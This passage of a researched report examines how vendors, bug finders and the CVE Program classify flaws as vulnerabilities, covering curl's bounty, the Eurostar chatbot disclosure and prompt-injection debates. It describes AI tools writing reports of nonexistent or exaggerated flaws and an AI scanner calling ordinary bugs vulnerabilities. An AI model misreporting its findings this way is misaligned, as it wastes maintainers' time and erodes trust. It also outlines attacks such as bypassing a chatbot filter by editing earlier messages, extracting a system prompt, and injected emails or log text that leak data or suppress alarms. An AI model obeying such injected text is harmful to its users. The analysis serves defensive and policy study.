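| Bug | The product failed | Anyone chose this behavior | The harm looks like the result of a policy |
| Unauthorized change | An employee caused it | The leadership wanted it | The output matches the leadership's views |

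Technical differences between the cases also explain much of this pattern. A company can plausibly say "misuse" only if the user asked for something forbidden. Grok's users asked for the images, but xAI couldn't have blamed users who asked about baseball when Grok brought up South Africa. These are also only a handful of cases, all famous, and companies are most likely to choose their words carefully in famous cases.

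OpenAI's two statements about minors make a better comparison because the technical facts are closer. In April 2025, accounts registered to minors asked for content that OpenAI's rules prohibited, ChatGPT provided it, and OpenAI called this a bug. Adam Raine was also a minor who asked for prohibited content, and his parents say ChatGPT provided it. In November, responding to a lawsuit, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT. It could have said in April that its terms of use forbade the minors' requests, but it was answering a journalist then, and blaming teenagers would have looked bad.

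The cases differ in ways that favor OpenAI. TechCrunch's testers usually needed only a few messages, while OpenAI says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to other people for help and that he got around its safeguards. The Raines reply that ChatGPT itself had told him it could discuss the subject for a story. If the chat logs support OpenAI, "misuse" describes something Adam did that the testers did not. If they support his parents, the main difference between the two statements is that OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit when it said "misuse."

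## curl and Eurostar: when reporters overstate a vulnerability

People who report flaws, like companies, have a stake in how those flaws are classified. They may gain a bounty, a reputation or a new customer if a flaw counts as a vulnerability, and usually gain nothing if it counts as an ordinary bug. Some of the best evidence of how often they overstate their case comes from curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers publish reports along with their verdicts.

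### Seven years of bounties at curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development. In *The pressure* (2026), he estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project began paying bounties through HackerOne in April 2019. Six years later, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, counted 520 reports. Only 78 of them, or 15%, described vulnerabilities, and another 104 described other bugs. Most of the rest were not applicable, "some more crazy than others". Only 11 were "AI slop", his term for AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist.

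curl then began receiving many slop reports. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that they made up about 20% of that year's submissions, and that only about 5% of submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all the time a volunteer had that week.

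In a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg described the milder measures he tried before ending the bounty. A form asked finders whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne's reputation penalties didn't deter newcomers, since they had no reputation to lose.

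The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* reports that curl had by then confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 for each one. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice in which the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

### After the money stopped

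The reports soon improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

Better AI models are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of the bounty, which may have driven off some people who were only after money but probably wasn't the main cause. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and curl's decision is very unlikely to have improved the reports sent to them.

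Finders also kept overstating their case when there was no bounty to win:

| Reports to curl | Volume | Confirmed vulnerabilities | "Just a bug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% | 20% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Not published |
| 2026, before Anthropic's scan | More than one a day by May | 15–16% in April | About 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

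Reporters who overstated a problem were typically wrong about the code, but now they more often find a real bug and call it a vulnerability. About 35% of the reports in the first six years pointed to a real problem of some sort, compared with well over half in 2026.

The clearest example is the last row of the table. curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's AI searches important open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the first delivery of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified 36 as bugs and three as neither. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg found the reports good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

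No bounty was at stake in that scan. Anthropic does benefit if its models appear to find many vulnerabilities, but a more mundane explanation is that an AI explicitly asked for vulnerabilities tends to produce some even when the software has no obvious problems, as *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a blog post by another software maintainer, observes. That maintainer received one report that treated the consequences of a stolen secret signing key as a flaw in the software. People also overstate problems without AI. Herzig and colleagues found that a third of the "bugs" in their sample were something else.

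But ignoring these finders would have been a mistake. In September an Anthropic employee used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading a file to it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the June 2026 release alone fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one from 2001.

A finder with a commercial motive can also be reliable. The security company AISLE uses its curl discoveries to advertise its product, and Stenberg credits it with 35 CVEs, more than any other group or individual has found in curl. A company that sends many reports to the same maintainers has a reputation to protect, unlike someone who can simply open a new account.

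### The CVE that curl refused

In December 2025, somebody reported a mistake in how curl checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If an address began with a dot, curl could accept a certificate that didn't cover it. Such an address is invalid in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's computer or network to make it work. The maintainers fixed the bug on December 8 and added tests for it, but they decided the risk was too remote for a CVE.

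curl is the CNA for its own software, so the decision was its own to make. The finder appealed to MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE Program, and the appeal reached curl on February 10, 2026. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* recounts how MITRE asked for the project's reasons and then asked again in May and June. On June 24 it sided with curl and refused to assign an identifier.

curl was judging its own product, and the bounty was still open when the report arrived, so a vulnerability label might have been worth money to the finder. But there is little sign that curl was protecting itself. It had already fixed the bug, and the discussion was public. On the day of MITRE's decision, curl released the version that fixed 18 other vulnerabilities, each with a CVE. MITRE also doesn't automatically agree with curl. When Stenberg earlier asked it to withdraw an identifier for something he didn't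 consider a security problem, it first responded that the issue "does deserve a CVE ID".

Stenberg's best argument is that every curl CVE creates work for people outside the dispute. Security teams all over the world have to find and update the affected copies, and neither the finder nor curl does that work for them. In the discussion that followed Stenberg's post about the appeal, someone who had recently fought off a similar demand joked that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV!"

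### Four findings about a train company's chatbot

In 2025 Ross Donald, head of core testing at the British security testing company Pen Test Partners, examined the customer service chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and continental Europe. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the four flaws he reported.

The two-part test for a vulnerability used throughout the earlier cases, a crossed boundary and a demonstrated impact, comes from a Promptfoo developer's criticism of this very report. Applied to each finding, it gives these results:

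| Finding | What Donald showed | Did it cross a boundary? | Did it harm anybody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail bypass | Eurostar's server checked only the newest message, so a user could alter earlier ones and get past the content filter | Only a filter on the user's own chat | No |
| Leaked instructions | The chatbot revealed its system prompt and the name of its model | No | No |
| Unfiltered web code | The chatbot could be made to display code in the chat window | No, only the tester's own browser | No |
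| Unchecked conversation numbers | The server accepted made-up identifiers such as "hello" | Unknown | Not shown |

The developer concluded that most of this was expected behavior or room for improvement, and that there was one minor web bug. That seems right for the first three findings. The chatbot answered general questions and had no access to bookings or accounts, so a user who got past the filter got only odd replies. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts themselves. The web code was a real programming mistake, but HackerOne doesn't normally count attacks that people can carry out only on themselves.

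The fourth finding is harder to dismiss. If one customer could write into another's conversation, the web code from the third finding might run in a stranger's browser, which would be a vulnerability by any definition. Donald didn't show that this was possible, but testing it on other customers would have broken the rules of Eurostar's program. Pen Test Partners told City AM, in *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that it had not tried to open anyone else's conversation. It is unfair to require reporters to demonstrate impact when the rules forbid them from doing so, and Eurostar could have settled the question by running the test on two accounts of its own.

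Donald was fairly careful about what he had found. According to Willing, he wrote that the injection exposed no other users' data and that "the bigger risk" would come if Eurostar connected the chatbot to personal information. Gemini's hidden-text problem became worse this way, so the warning was sensible, though it concerned a product that didn't exist yet. Some of the press went further. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* called the flaws "critical", and City AM's headline described customers as "exposed", although Eurostar said in the article that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Either story is good publicity for a company that sells security tests.

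### How Eurostar received the report

Eurostar handled the report badly. The weakness of the findings doesn't excuse this, because nobody there seems to have read them for weeks. Pen Test Partners emailed the published address on June 11, 2025, and again a week later, but got no answer. On July 7 a colleague of Donald's reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn and was told to use the disclosure program, which they had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that program and had no record of the original email.

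During this exchange, a Eurostar security executive suggested that Pen Test Partners' persistence could look like blackmail. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and there had been none. Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that it had dealt promptly with any issues found in early testing. Pen Test Partners published on December 22, after Eurostar had made some fixes, but Donald still didn't know whether every issue was fully fixed.

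The Eurostar inbox that lost a report about a harmless system prompt would also have lost a report about stolen passwords. Donald wondered how many other disclosures had disappeared when Eurostar changed its system, but the number is not public.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability at all?

Two of Donald's four findings relied on prompt injection or something close to it, and security researchers disagree about whether to report prompt injection as a vulnerability. Joseph Thacker, who hunts for bug bounties in AI products, used to treat it as one. His *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* now argues that in about 95% of cases it is only a way of delivering an attack, and that the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do next. Thacker estimated the 95% from experience.

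Thacker's example is an assistant that summarizes email. A hostile message might make it leak the summary through an image that loads automatically, an email it sends, or a web page it fetches. All three attacks start with the same kind of message, but each needs its own fix. The application can block images from unknown sites, ask the user before sending mail, and refuse to open addresses the model made up. These fixes don't require the model to stop following hostile instructions.

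As an example of the other 5%, Thacker describes an AI that reads security logs and decides when to raise an alarm. An attacker who gets text into the logs can stop it from raising one. The harm is the model's wrong judgment, so there is nothing to block, and having a human check every log entry would defeat the purpose of the product. In such cases, Thacker would call the injection itself a vulnerability.

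This matters to triagers because they often close a second report of "prompt injection" as a duplicate of the first. In the email example, two leaks would then stay open and two finders would go unpaid. Thacker says he has lost money this way, so he has a financial interest in the argument. The rule is still good, because when two reports need different repairs, fixing one leaves the other open. Thacker also asks finders to name the leak in the report's title instead of the injection.

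Michael Bargury, a security researcher, objects to reporting individual prompt injections privately. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that a vendor who blocks one prompt protects hardly anybody, because another will work, often on the same day, and that announcing a fix makes customers feel safer than they are. Bargury would treat injections like malware, which security companies handle by sharing samples publicly and quickly, without anybody claiming that blocking one sample fixes malware. He calls the danger "a design choice" that trades safety for power, and he thinks customers deserve to see that trade.

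Bargury uses much the same words as vendors do when they close a report as a limitation, but he concludes that everybody should hear about it, while they usually conclude that there is nothing to announce. His argument fits Anthropic's repair of its code reviewer well, since the company blocked the one command Guan had used and told existing users nothing.

One weakness of the comparison with malware is that most malware samples companies share are already in criminals' hands, whereas a researcher's new prompt may not be, and publishing it gives attackers something that works today. Bargury makes an exception for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which he thinks finders should still disclose to the vendor. That exception covers a good deal, including EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and all three of Thacker's email leaks, which all involved a route out of the system that the vendor could close. So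 Thacker and Bargury would handle most serious cases similarly, with finders telling the vendor about the open route but not expecting recognition for the prompt.

### Why an honest vendor refuses valid reports

A triager who sees mostly bad reports has a good reason to refuse the next one that looks bad. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports. The two rates of valid reports below resemble curl's in good and bad times, and the other numbers are invented. At first glance, 70% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones look promising. A proper check takes four hours, and finding a real vulnerability is worth 100 hours of work to the vendor and its users.

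The promising reports are worth checking at either rate. The others are a closer call:

| | 15% of reports are valid | 5% of reports are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 150 | 50 |
| Reports that look weak | 725 | 775 |
| Valid reports among the weak-looking ones | 45 | 15 |
| Time to check all the weak-looking ones | 2,900 hours | 3,100 hours |
| Value of what the vendor would find | 4,500 hours | 1,500 hours |
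| Sensible decision | Check them | Refuse them |
| Valid reports refused | 0 | 15 of 50 |

At the lower rate, the vendor loses 30% of its valid reports without bad intent. A triager who rejects a weak-looking report is right 98% of the time, so the habit is hard to break.

Suppose a selfish vendor counts only half the value of each discovery, because its users bear the rest of the harm. At the 15% rate, the weak-looking reports are worth 2,250 hours to this vendor but would take 2,900 to check, so it refuses them and misses 45 valid ones. At the 5% rate, it behaves like the honest vendor. An outsider therefore can't distinguish bias from overload from refusals alone when most reports are bad. The difference appears when reports improve and the honest vendor starts checking more of them while the selfish one doesn't.

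The example assumes that the vendor has as many hours as it can usefully spend, but volunteers don't. At four hours each, two reports a week take about 400 hours a year, and one a day takes nearly 1,500. This is why curl's problems grew in 2026 even though the reports got better. The reports are also harder to sort at a glance, because an AI can now produce in minutes the detailed write-up and working demonstration that used to show somebody had put in the effort.

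The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, closing their reporting form for the month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly their best decision in a long while. The rules for CNAs require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities, but no such emergency arose. When the form reopened in August, Stenberg doubted that attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he couldn't yet be sure.

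The pressure has since changed which flaws curl labels as vulnerabilities. In November, Stenberg wrote that curl was gradually raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now classified more of the unlikely cases as bugs. A flaw that would have received a CVE in 2025 might therefore not get one today, even though the flaw is the same and withholding the CVE saves nobody a bounty. Stenberg had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but his *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* explains that he couldn't, because someone else would then assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's appeals process.

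curl's users lose less from this than a commercial vendor's customers might, because the maintainers generally repair the bug under either label. Since October 26, they have also required finders to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can dispute the verdict. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before the repaired version comes out. Stenberg considered the risk that somebody would publish a severe flaw by mistake, believing it to be minor, and decided that it was small. He had hardly ever seen a finder understate a problem.

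## The CVE Program: who may name a vulnerability when the vendor objects

The curl project assigns CVEs for its own software, but it can't keep a flaw off the public list just by calling it a bug rather than a vulnerability. The CVE Program lets a finder appeal the vendor's decision, and if the appeal succeeds, another organization can publish the record. No other arrangement has done as much to stop vendors from deciding alone what counts as a vulnerability.

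### How the rules define a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". An attacker might read a private file, alter it or make it unavailable to its owner. The definition also covers behavior that lets somebody violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" limits the vendor's power to choose which boundaries count. For example, Microsoft doesn't promise to defend User Account Control, but a finder could argue that a prompt asking for an administrator's consent implies a policy.

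Most of the rules for judging a flaw are recommendations. Other CNAs should agree when a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for when the vendor decides that it doesn't. A CNA that can't decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

Other recommendations help vendors. One is that a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique usually isn't a vulnerability, so most rewordings that get a request past an AI content filter wouldn't count. Another is that CNAs should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented risk that an authorized user chose to take. This exception probably helps Anthropic with Guan's attack on its code reviewer, which worked only where maintainers had loosened GitHub's default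 settings.

### The vendor's right of first refusal

Each CNA has an approved scope, usually its own products. The CNA whose scope best fits a flaw, normally the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This is practical because the vendor knows which versions contain the faulty code, and a clear order of priority makes it less likely that two organizations will name the same flaw. The CVE Program also advertises this first chance as a benefit of becoming a CNA.

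Organizations called roots supervise the CNAs. MITRE and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, are top-level roots. There are also CNAs of last resort, which name flaws when no other CNA can or will, and MITRE operates one of them. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public:

| Situation | Next step under the rules |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If so, it must have another CNA assign an identifier, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
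| The flaw isn't public, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign | Another CNA with a suitable scope may assign, or the finder may ask a CNA of last resort |
| The flaw isn't public, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability | The finder has to go through the dispute process |

A finder whose report the vendor denies therefore has a reason to publish, because publication obliges a root to make a decision. This incentive fits Schneier's argument for full disclosure, but it is awkward for a program that works alongside coordinated disclosure.

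MITRE says it can assign an identifier for another CNA's product after a valid dispute over that CNA's refusal. It says this is common when a CNA has a "bug bar" and assigns identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Once the vendor confirms its refusal, MITRE handles the appeal alongside its other pending requests, without giving it priority. The appeal against curl took more than four months after it reached the project, even though the bug was already public.

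### One contested report, step by step

In January 2026 the CVE Board, which approves the program's rules, discussed a dispute that a vendor lost. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) identify the vendor only as CNA1 and a second organization only as CNA2.

A researcher reported a flaw to CNA1, which didn't consider it a vulnerability. CNA2 took up the researcher's case and appealed to MITRE as the top-level root. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, but they disagreed about whether the flaw was a vulnerability. After a request for more time to consult the researcher and the software's maintainer, CNA2 published the record itself.

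The minutes don't identify the flaw, so outsiders can't judge whether CNA1 was selfish or cautious. Board members acknowledged that the existing guidance doesn't clearly cover every case. They also discussed when the 72 hours begin, and the answer was only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, a vendor can delay the process by never reaching a decision. Under the stricter written rule for public flaws, a vendor's silence is enough to bring in a root. The Board agreed that clearer documentation would help, but the August revision lists no change to this rule.

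CNA1 could still have objected to the published record. Under the CVE Program's first procedure (2022), it would have sent its reasons to CNA2, which had three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. If CNA2 rejected the objection, CNA1 could have appealed to a root, then to a top-level root and finally to the Council of Roots. The Council may decline to hear a case, and its decisions are final. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a second version of this policy took effect in July 2025, so the deadlines may have changed.

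If the objection is reasonable but the record's owner won't change the record, the 2022 procedure has a CNA of last resort add a "disputed" tag and explain the disagreement. The current rules require members of the program to show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. A customer's scanner can still find the flaw, and the customer can read why the vendor thinks it is harmless.

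A few records carry the "disputed" tag from the start, because everyone agrees that the bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability. The 2022 policy also states that a patch doesn't prove a bug was a vulnerability, so a quiet fix isn't necessarily an admission that it was one.

### How often appeals succeed

The CVE Program doesn't appear to publish how many refusals finders appeal or how many of those appeals they win, and it may not know the success rate itself. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1 include a task to compile a list of all open disputed records, so the Board evidently had no current list. Three months later, participants complained that handling disputes by email made individual cases hard to track.

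MITRE says that disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether to publish one. This fits the incentives, since a vendor that dislikes a record has staff to contest it, while a finder whose report the vendor rejects may move on to another product.

The two appeals described so far had opposite outcomes (curl won and CNA1 lost), so MITRE at least doesn't always side with the same party. Anyone could count the "disputed" tags in the public database, but the count would miss every refusal that never led to a record, which is where a vendor's bias would do the most damage.

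### Does the design correct the bias?

The appeal makes it harder for a vendor to suppress a label when somebody is determined to get it published, but it does much less to change the vendor's incentive to withhold it. In the cost model, a vendor withholds the label when the expected cost of getting caught is small. A vendor that loses an appeal gets the public record it was trying to avoid, and perhaps some bad press, but it pays no fine. The CVE also doesn't oblige it to pay the finder a bounty.

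The program can discipline a CNA for serious or repeated violations, and the Board can remove it, but removal is too drastic for an ordinary disagreement. In September 2026 the Board asked for a plan with intermediate steps such as notice and retraining, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The immediate problem was that a CNA had been putting several vulnerabilities into one record, which it said saved work as the number of flaws grew. The Board planned to require one identifier per vulnerability, which until then had been only a recommendation. The requirement would affect how CNAs count the flaws they accept, but would not oblige them to accept any.

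The Board includes employees of Microsoft, GitHub, Red Hat and Broadcom, alongside government officials and independent members. Its members know the work, and no single company controls the rules, but vendors as a group have an interest in keeping CVE assignment a matter of judgment.

Board members also disagree about what to do with records that stay disputed forever. At the October 2025 meeting, some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides and let customers decide based on how they use the product. The second approach suits a large company with a security team, but a small business probably can't tell which side is right.

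### The Linux kernel's many CVEs

A CNA can also be too generous with identifiers, as the Linux kernel project shows. The project became a CNA in February 2024 and issued thousands of identifiers within a year. Its developers explain in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this often isn't evident when the bug is fixed. They therefore choose to be overly cautious and assign identifiers to a very wide range of fixes.

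This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it follows the program's advice to err on the side of assigning. It also adds very little work or expense for the project, because the developers have already fixed the bug by the time they assign the CVE, and the project pays no bounties. Kernel developers have long told users to install every stable update rather than pick out the security fixes, and a long list of CVEs supports that advice.

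The people who read the records have to do the extra work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 4,000 kernel records a year and spends 15 minutes checking whether each one affects it. That takes 1,000 hours, or more than half of one employee's time. Many of the records concern drivers for hardware the company doesn't own. Critics complain that the trivial flaws make the dangerous ones harder to find, and customers or auditors may still expect the company to account for every CVE.

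The records name the affected source files, so a company that knows which parts of Linux it uses can automatically discard many of the records. The complaint is therefore weaker for such companies, but just as serious for other users. The kernel project and curl have moved in opposite directions on how they treat unlikely dangers, and neither earns anything from its choice. A customer who compares products by counting CVEs would be comparing the projects' policies more than their safety.

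### Applying the rules to AI

Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. OpenAI therefore can't refuse a CVE simply because a flaw is in a chatbot. But vendors can still refuse if they have another reason, and they can usually say that the failure had no security impact.

By October 2025 the program's AI working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering problems including prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group emphasized that most problems arise in the applications built on a model rather than the model itself. The Board also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. In EchoLeak, the weakness was Copilot's susceptibility to prompt injection, the vulnerability was the route the files took out,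 and the exploit was the particular email. Only the vulnerability gets a CVE, which fits Thacker's view.

Some flaws are harder to divide, such as Gemini's tendency to follow invisible text, which affected Calendar, Jules and Antigravity. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code must share one identifier. It is debatable whether a model's learned weights count as shared code, and whether a model that has become better at reading hidden characters has a new vulnerability. The rules do allow for changes over time, and give the example of an old encryption method that faster computers have made insecure.

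Another rule applies to the Model Context Protocol. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functionality, the vulnerable product gets its own CVE if that functionality can be used securely. If it cannot, a single CVE covers the problem. Developers can use stdio securely by keeping untrusted users away from the settings, so the rule supports the outcome of that dispute, in which products built on Anthropic's libraries received identifiers and the libraries did not. OX would have a better argument under the recommendation on insecure defaults, though Anthropic's documentation weakens it.

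Hosted models are harder to catalog because a company can change them at any time without giving customers a version number. A CVE record must identify an affected product, but it can use dates to do so, and there is a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. CNAs should also assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so a vendor can't easily cite the lack of a safe version as a reason to stay silent.

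Failures that happen only some of the time are harder, because the vendor will struggle to show that it has fixed them. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts is still exploitable, since an attacker can try it a thousand times. If it still works 1% of the time after an attempted fix, there is a 37% chance that 100 tests in a row will miss it. The vendor would need about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%, and another wording of the attack might work anyway. For a model, "fixed" in a CVE record can mean only that the attack has become rare, unless the vendor has blocked the route by which it causes harm.

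### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic must assign CVEs

Both companies may assign CVEs for their own products, but neither has a general duty to do so. The program recommends assigning an identifier when a vulnerability is public or soon will be, and recommends disclosure when a flaw could do significant harm or when people outside the company need to act. It requires neither, even for a critical flaw.

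Under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that users install, but generally not for flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). To qualify, a flaw must be exploitable and "important", and must come to light outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around OpenAI's content policies.

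Excluding jailbreaks fits the program's definition of a vulnerability fairly well, since most jailbreaks don't affect anybody's data or access. Excluding server flaws is more doubtful. The word "generally" leaves OpenAI room for exceptions, but the program's rules don't allow a refusal solely because a product is hosted in the cloud, and customers may still need a warning even when they have nothing to install. ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers, so this policy could keep many of its most serious flaws off the CVE list.

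OpenAI's policy may make appeals easier, though probably not on purpose. A root has to decide whether a publicly known flaw is a vulnerability if the CNA has announced in advance that it won't assign identifiers for that kind of flaw. Somebody who published an attack that steals data through ChatGPT's servers could therefore ask MITRE for a decision without waiting for OpenAI to refuse.

Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan) describes the scope as the software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. Before that, Anthropic had no right of first refusal over flaws in Claude Code, and GitHub assigned the identifier for the Hugging Face flaw in June. Joining the program gave Anthropic an official way to warn its users and more control over how its own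 flaws are labeled.

### AI companies as finders

The CVE Program is also preparing for AI companies to name flaws in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial. The document doesn't list the participants, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates, because both use their models to search for flaws in important software.

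A participating company must have a person check each finding and provide evidence that others can reproduce. If the software's maker isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell the maker that it can get an identifier from a CNA of its choice. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can do so itself. It must not assign an identifier for a product whose maker is a CNA. OpenAI therefore can't use the pilot to name a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic can't use it to name one in ChatGPT, and neither can overrule curl. The pilot widens coverage of software that has no CNA, but it doesn't stop vendors from judging their own products.

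The pilot's reporting standard is also higher than the one OpenAI applies to itself. Participants should get a CVE for any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the program's criteria, "regardless of severity level". OpenAI names only important flaws in its own products, though it can repair many of those without any action by users.

Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that earlier, by May 22, Anthropic knew of 97 patched flaws, 88 of which had a CVE or a GitHub advisory. Open-source maintainers, who mostly gain nothing by hiding a flaw, evidently give most of the flaws they fix a public label. This count doesn't cover how they treat findings they reject or haven't yet reached.

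The Board discussed the pilot twice in August. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 5 confirm that it doesn't change the rules for existing CNAs. Two weeks later, the Board asked a small group to look into concerns about scope, duplicate findings and credit (CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19).

### More reports, and the same people to judge them

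More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the program's online conference on AI and vulnerability discovery on July 30. The conference notes (CVE Program, 2026) describe a large rise in reports, and many participants complained of ordinary bugs "framed as vulnerabilities". Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI tools tend to exaggerate severity when asked only for a score, and do better when they assess each part of the CVSS separately. Organizers called their survey a trial run. The largest group of participants (31%) mainly evaluates reports, assigns CVEs or coordinates disclosure, so the answers may reflect the burden more than the benefits.

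Public counts also rose. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher, told the conference that this kind of growth is not a catastrophe, because CVE is a naming system, more names can mean that people are documenting flaws better, and only a small fraction of CVEs require urgent action.

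Even if Gamblin is right about the risk, the growth is a problem for appeals. Finders turn to CNAs of last resort when a vendor refuses a report. CISA's Daniel Larson explained that these CNAs increasingly have to make decisions with incomplete technical information, while the vendors they depend on for expertise are too busy to check the findings. A vendor risks less by refusing when the queue is longer, because a correction that arrives after six months does little for customers who were exposed in the meantime.

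*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that CISA, in guidance dated August 25, told federal agencies that the CVE list isn't comprehensive and that they should also fix flaws missing from it. An agency that follows this advice doesn't have to wait for the vendor to agree that a flaw is a vulnerability, but it still has to learn about the flaw from someone.

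## Bounties, deadlines and legal duties meant to correct the bias

A finder can appeal to the CVE Program only after the vendor has refused a report. Other remedies are meant to discourage vendors from refusing. Some companies pay for reports of failures that don't count as security flaws, and some finders publish after a fixed deadline. Researchers have built a form that sends one report to many organizations, and lawmakers now require companies to report certain events to a government.

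### Paying for a report when there is no repair

The idea of paying people to report AI failures other than security flaws is older than ChatGPT. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that AI developers try "bias and safety bounties". They worried that outsiders couldn't check companies' claims about their own systems. They wrote that people trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions that keep flying safe, and that the manufacturer's publicity contributes little to that trust.

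An ordinary bounty pays for flaws that the vendor can repair. A company that pays for reports of safety failures will also receive some about failures it can't repair. These may still be worth paying for, because the company can warn users, withdraw a feature or try the same attack on its next model. OpenAI's early rules excluded model failures from its bounty, partly because nobody could fix them directly.

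The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, tested this in August 2024 with its language model OLMo. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of the experiment, reports that 495 hackers took part. A panel from OLMo's safety program paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change, so hackers could earn money for reporting a failure that nobody knew how to fix. Similarly, Anthropic may now pay $100 for a report that improves its documentation. In both cases the vendor's own staff decide whether the report was useful.

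A separate safety program can also accept reports that the security program refuses. If staff can move reports between the two programs, as at OpenAI, finders have less reason to present a safety failure as a security flaw.

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, as of 2026 OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six reports since July 2025, a start date eight months before OpenAI announced the public program. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people know about the program, or that OpenAI may be keeping its costs down.

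Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right, because the company doesn't publish how many reports it rejected or why. Six rewards could come from ten reports or a thousand. The essay recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with the reasons for each decision. This would take OpenAI little effort and would let outsiders compare its decisions with its rules, as Vojtěšek did with Microsoft's.

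A company can also open a safety program and use it to avoid calling flaws "vulnerabilities". In the cost model, accepting one security report meant paying $5,000 each for fifty similar ones, or $250,000. If the company moves all fifty to a safety program that pays $250 each, it pays $12,500 and may not have to publish a CVE. The finder gets some money and the company learns about the flaw, but customers learn no more than if the company had refused the report.

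### Project Zero's 90 days

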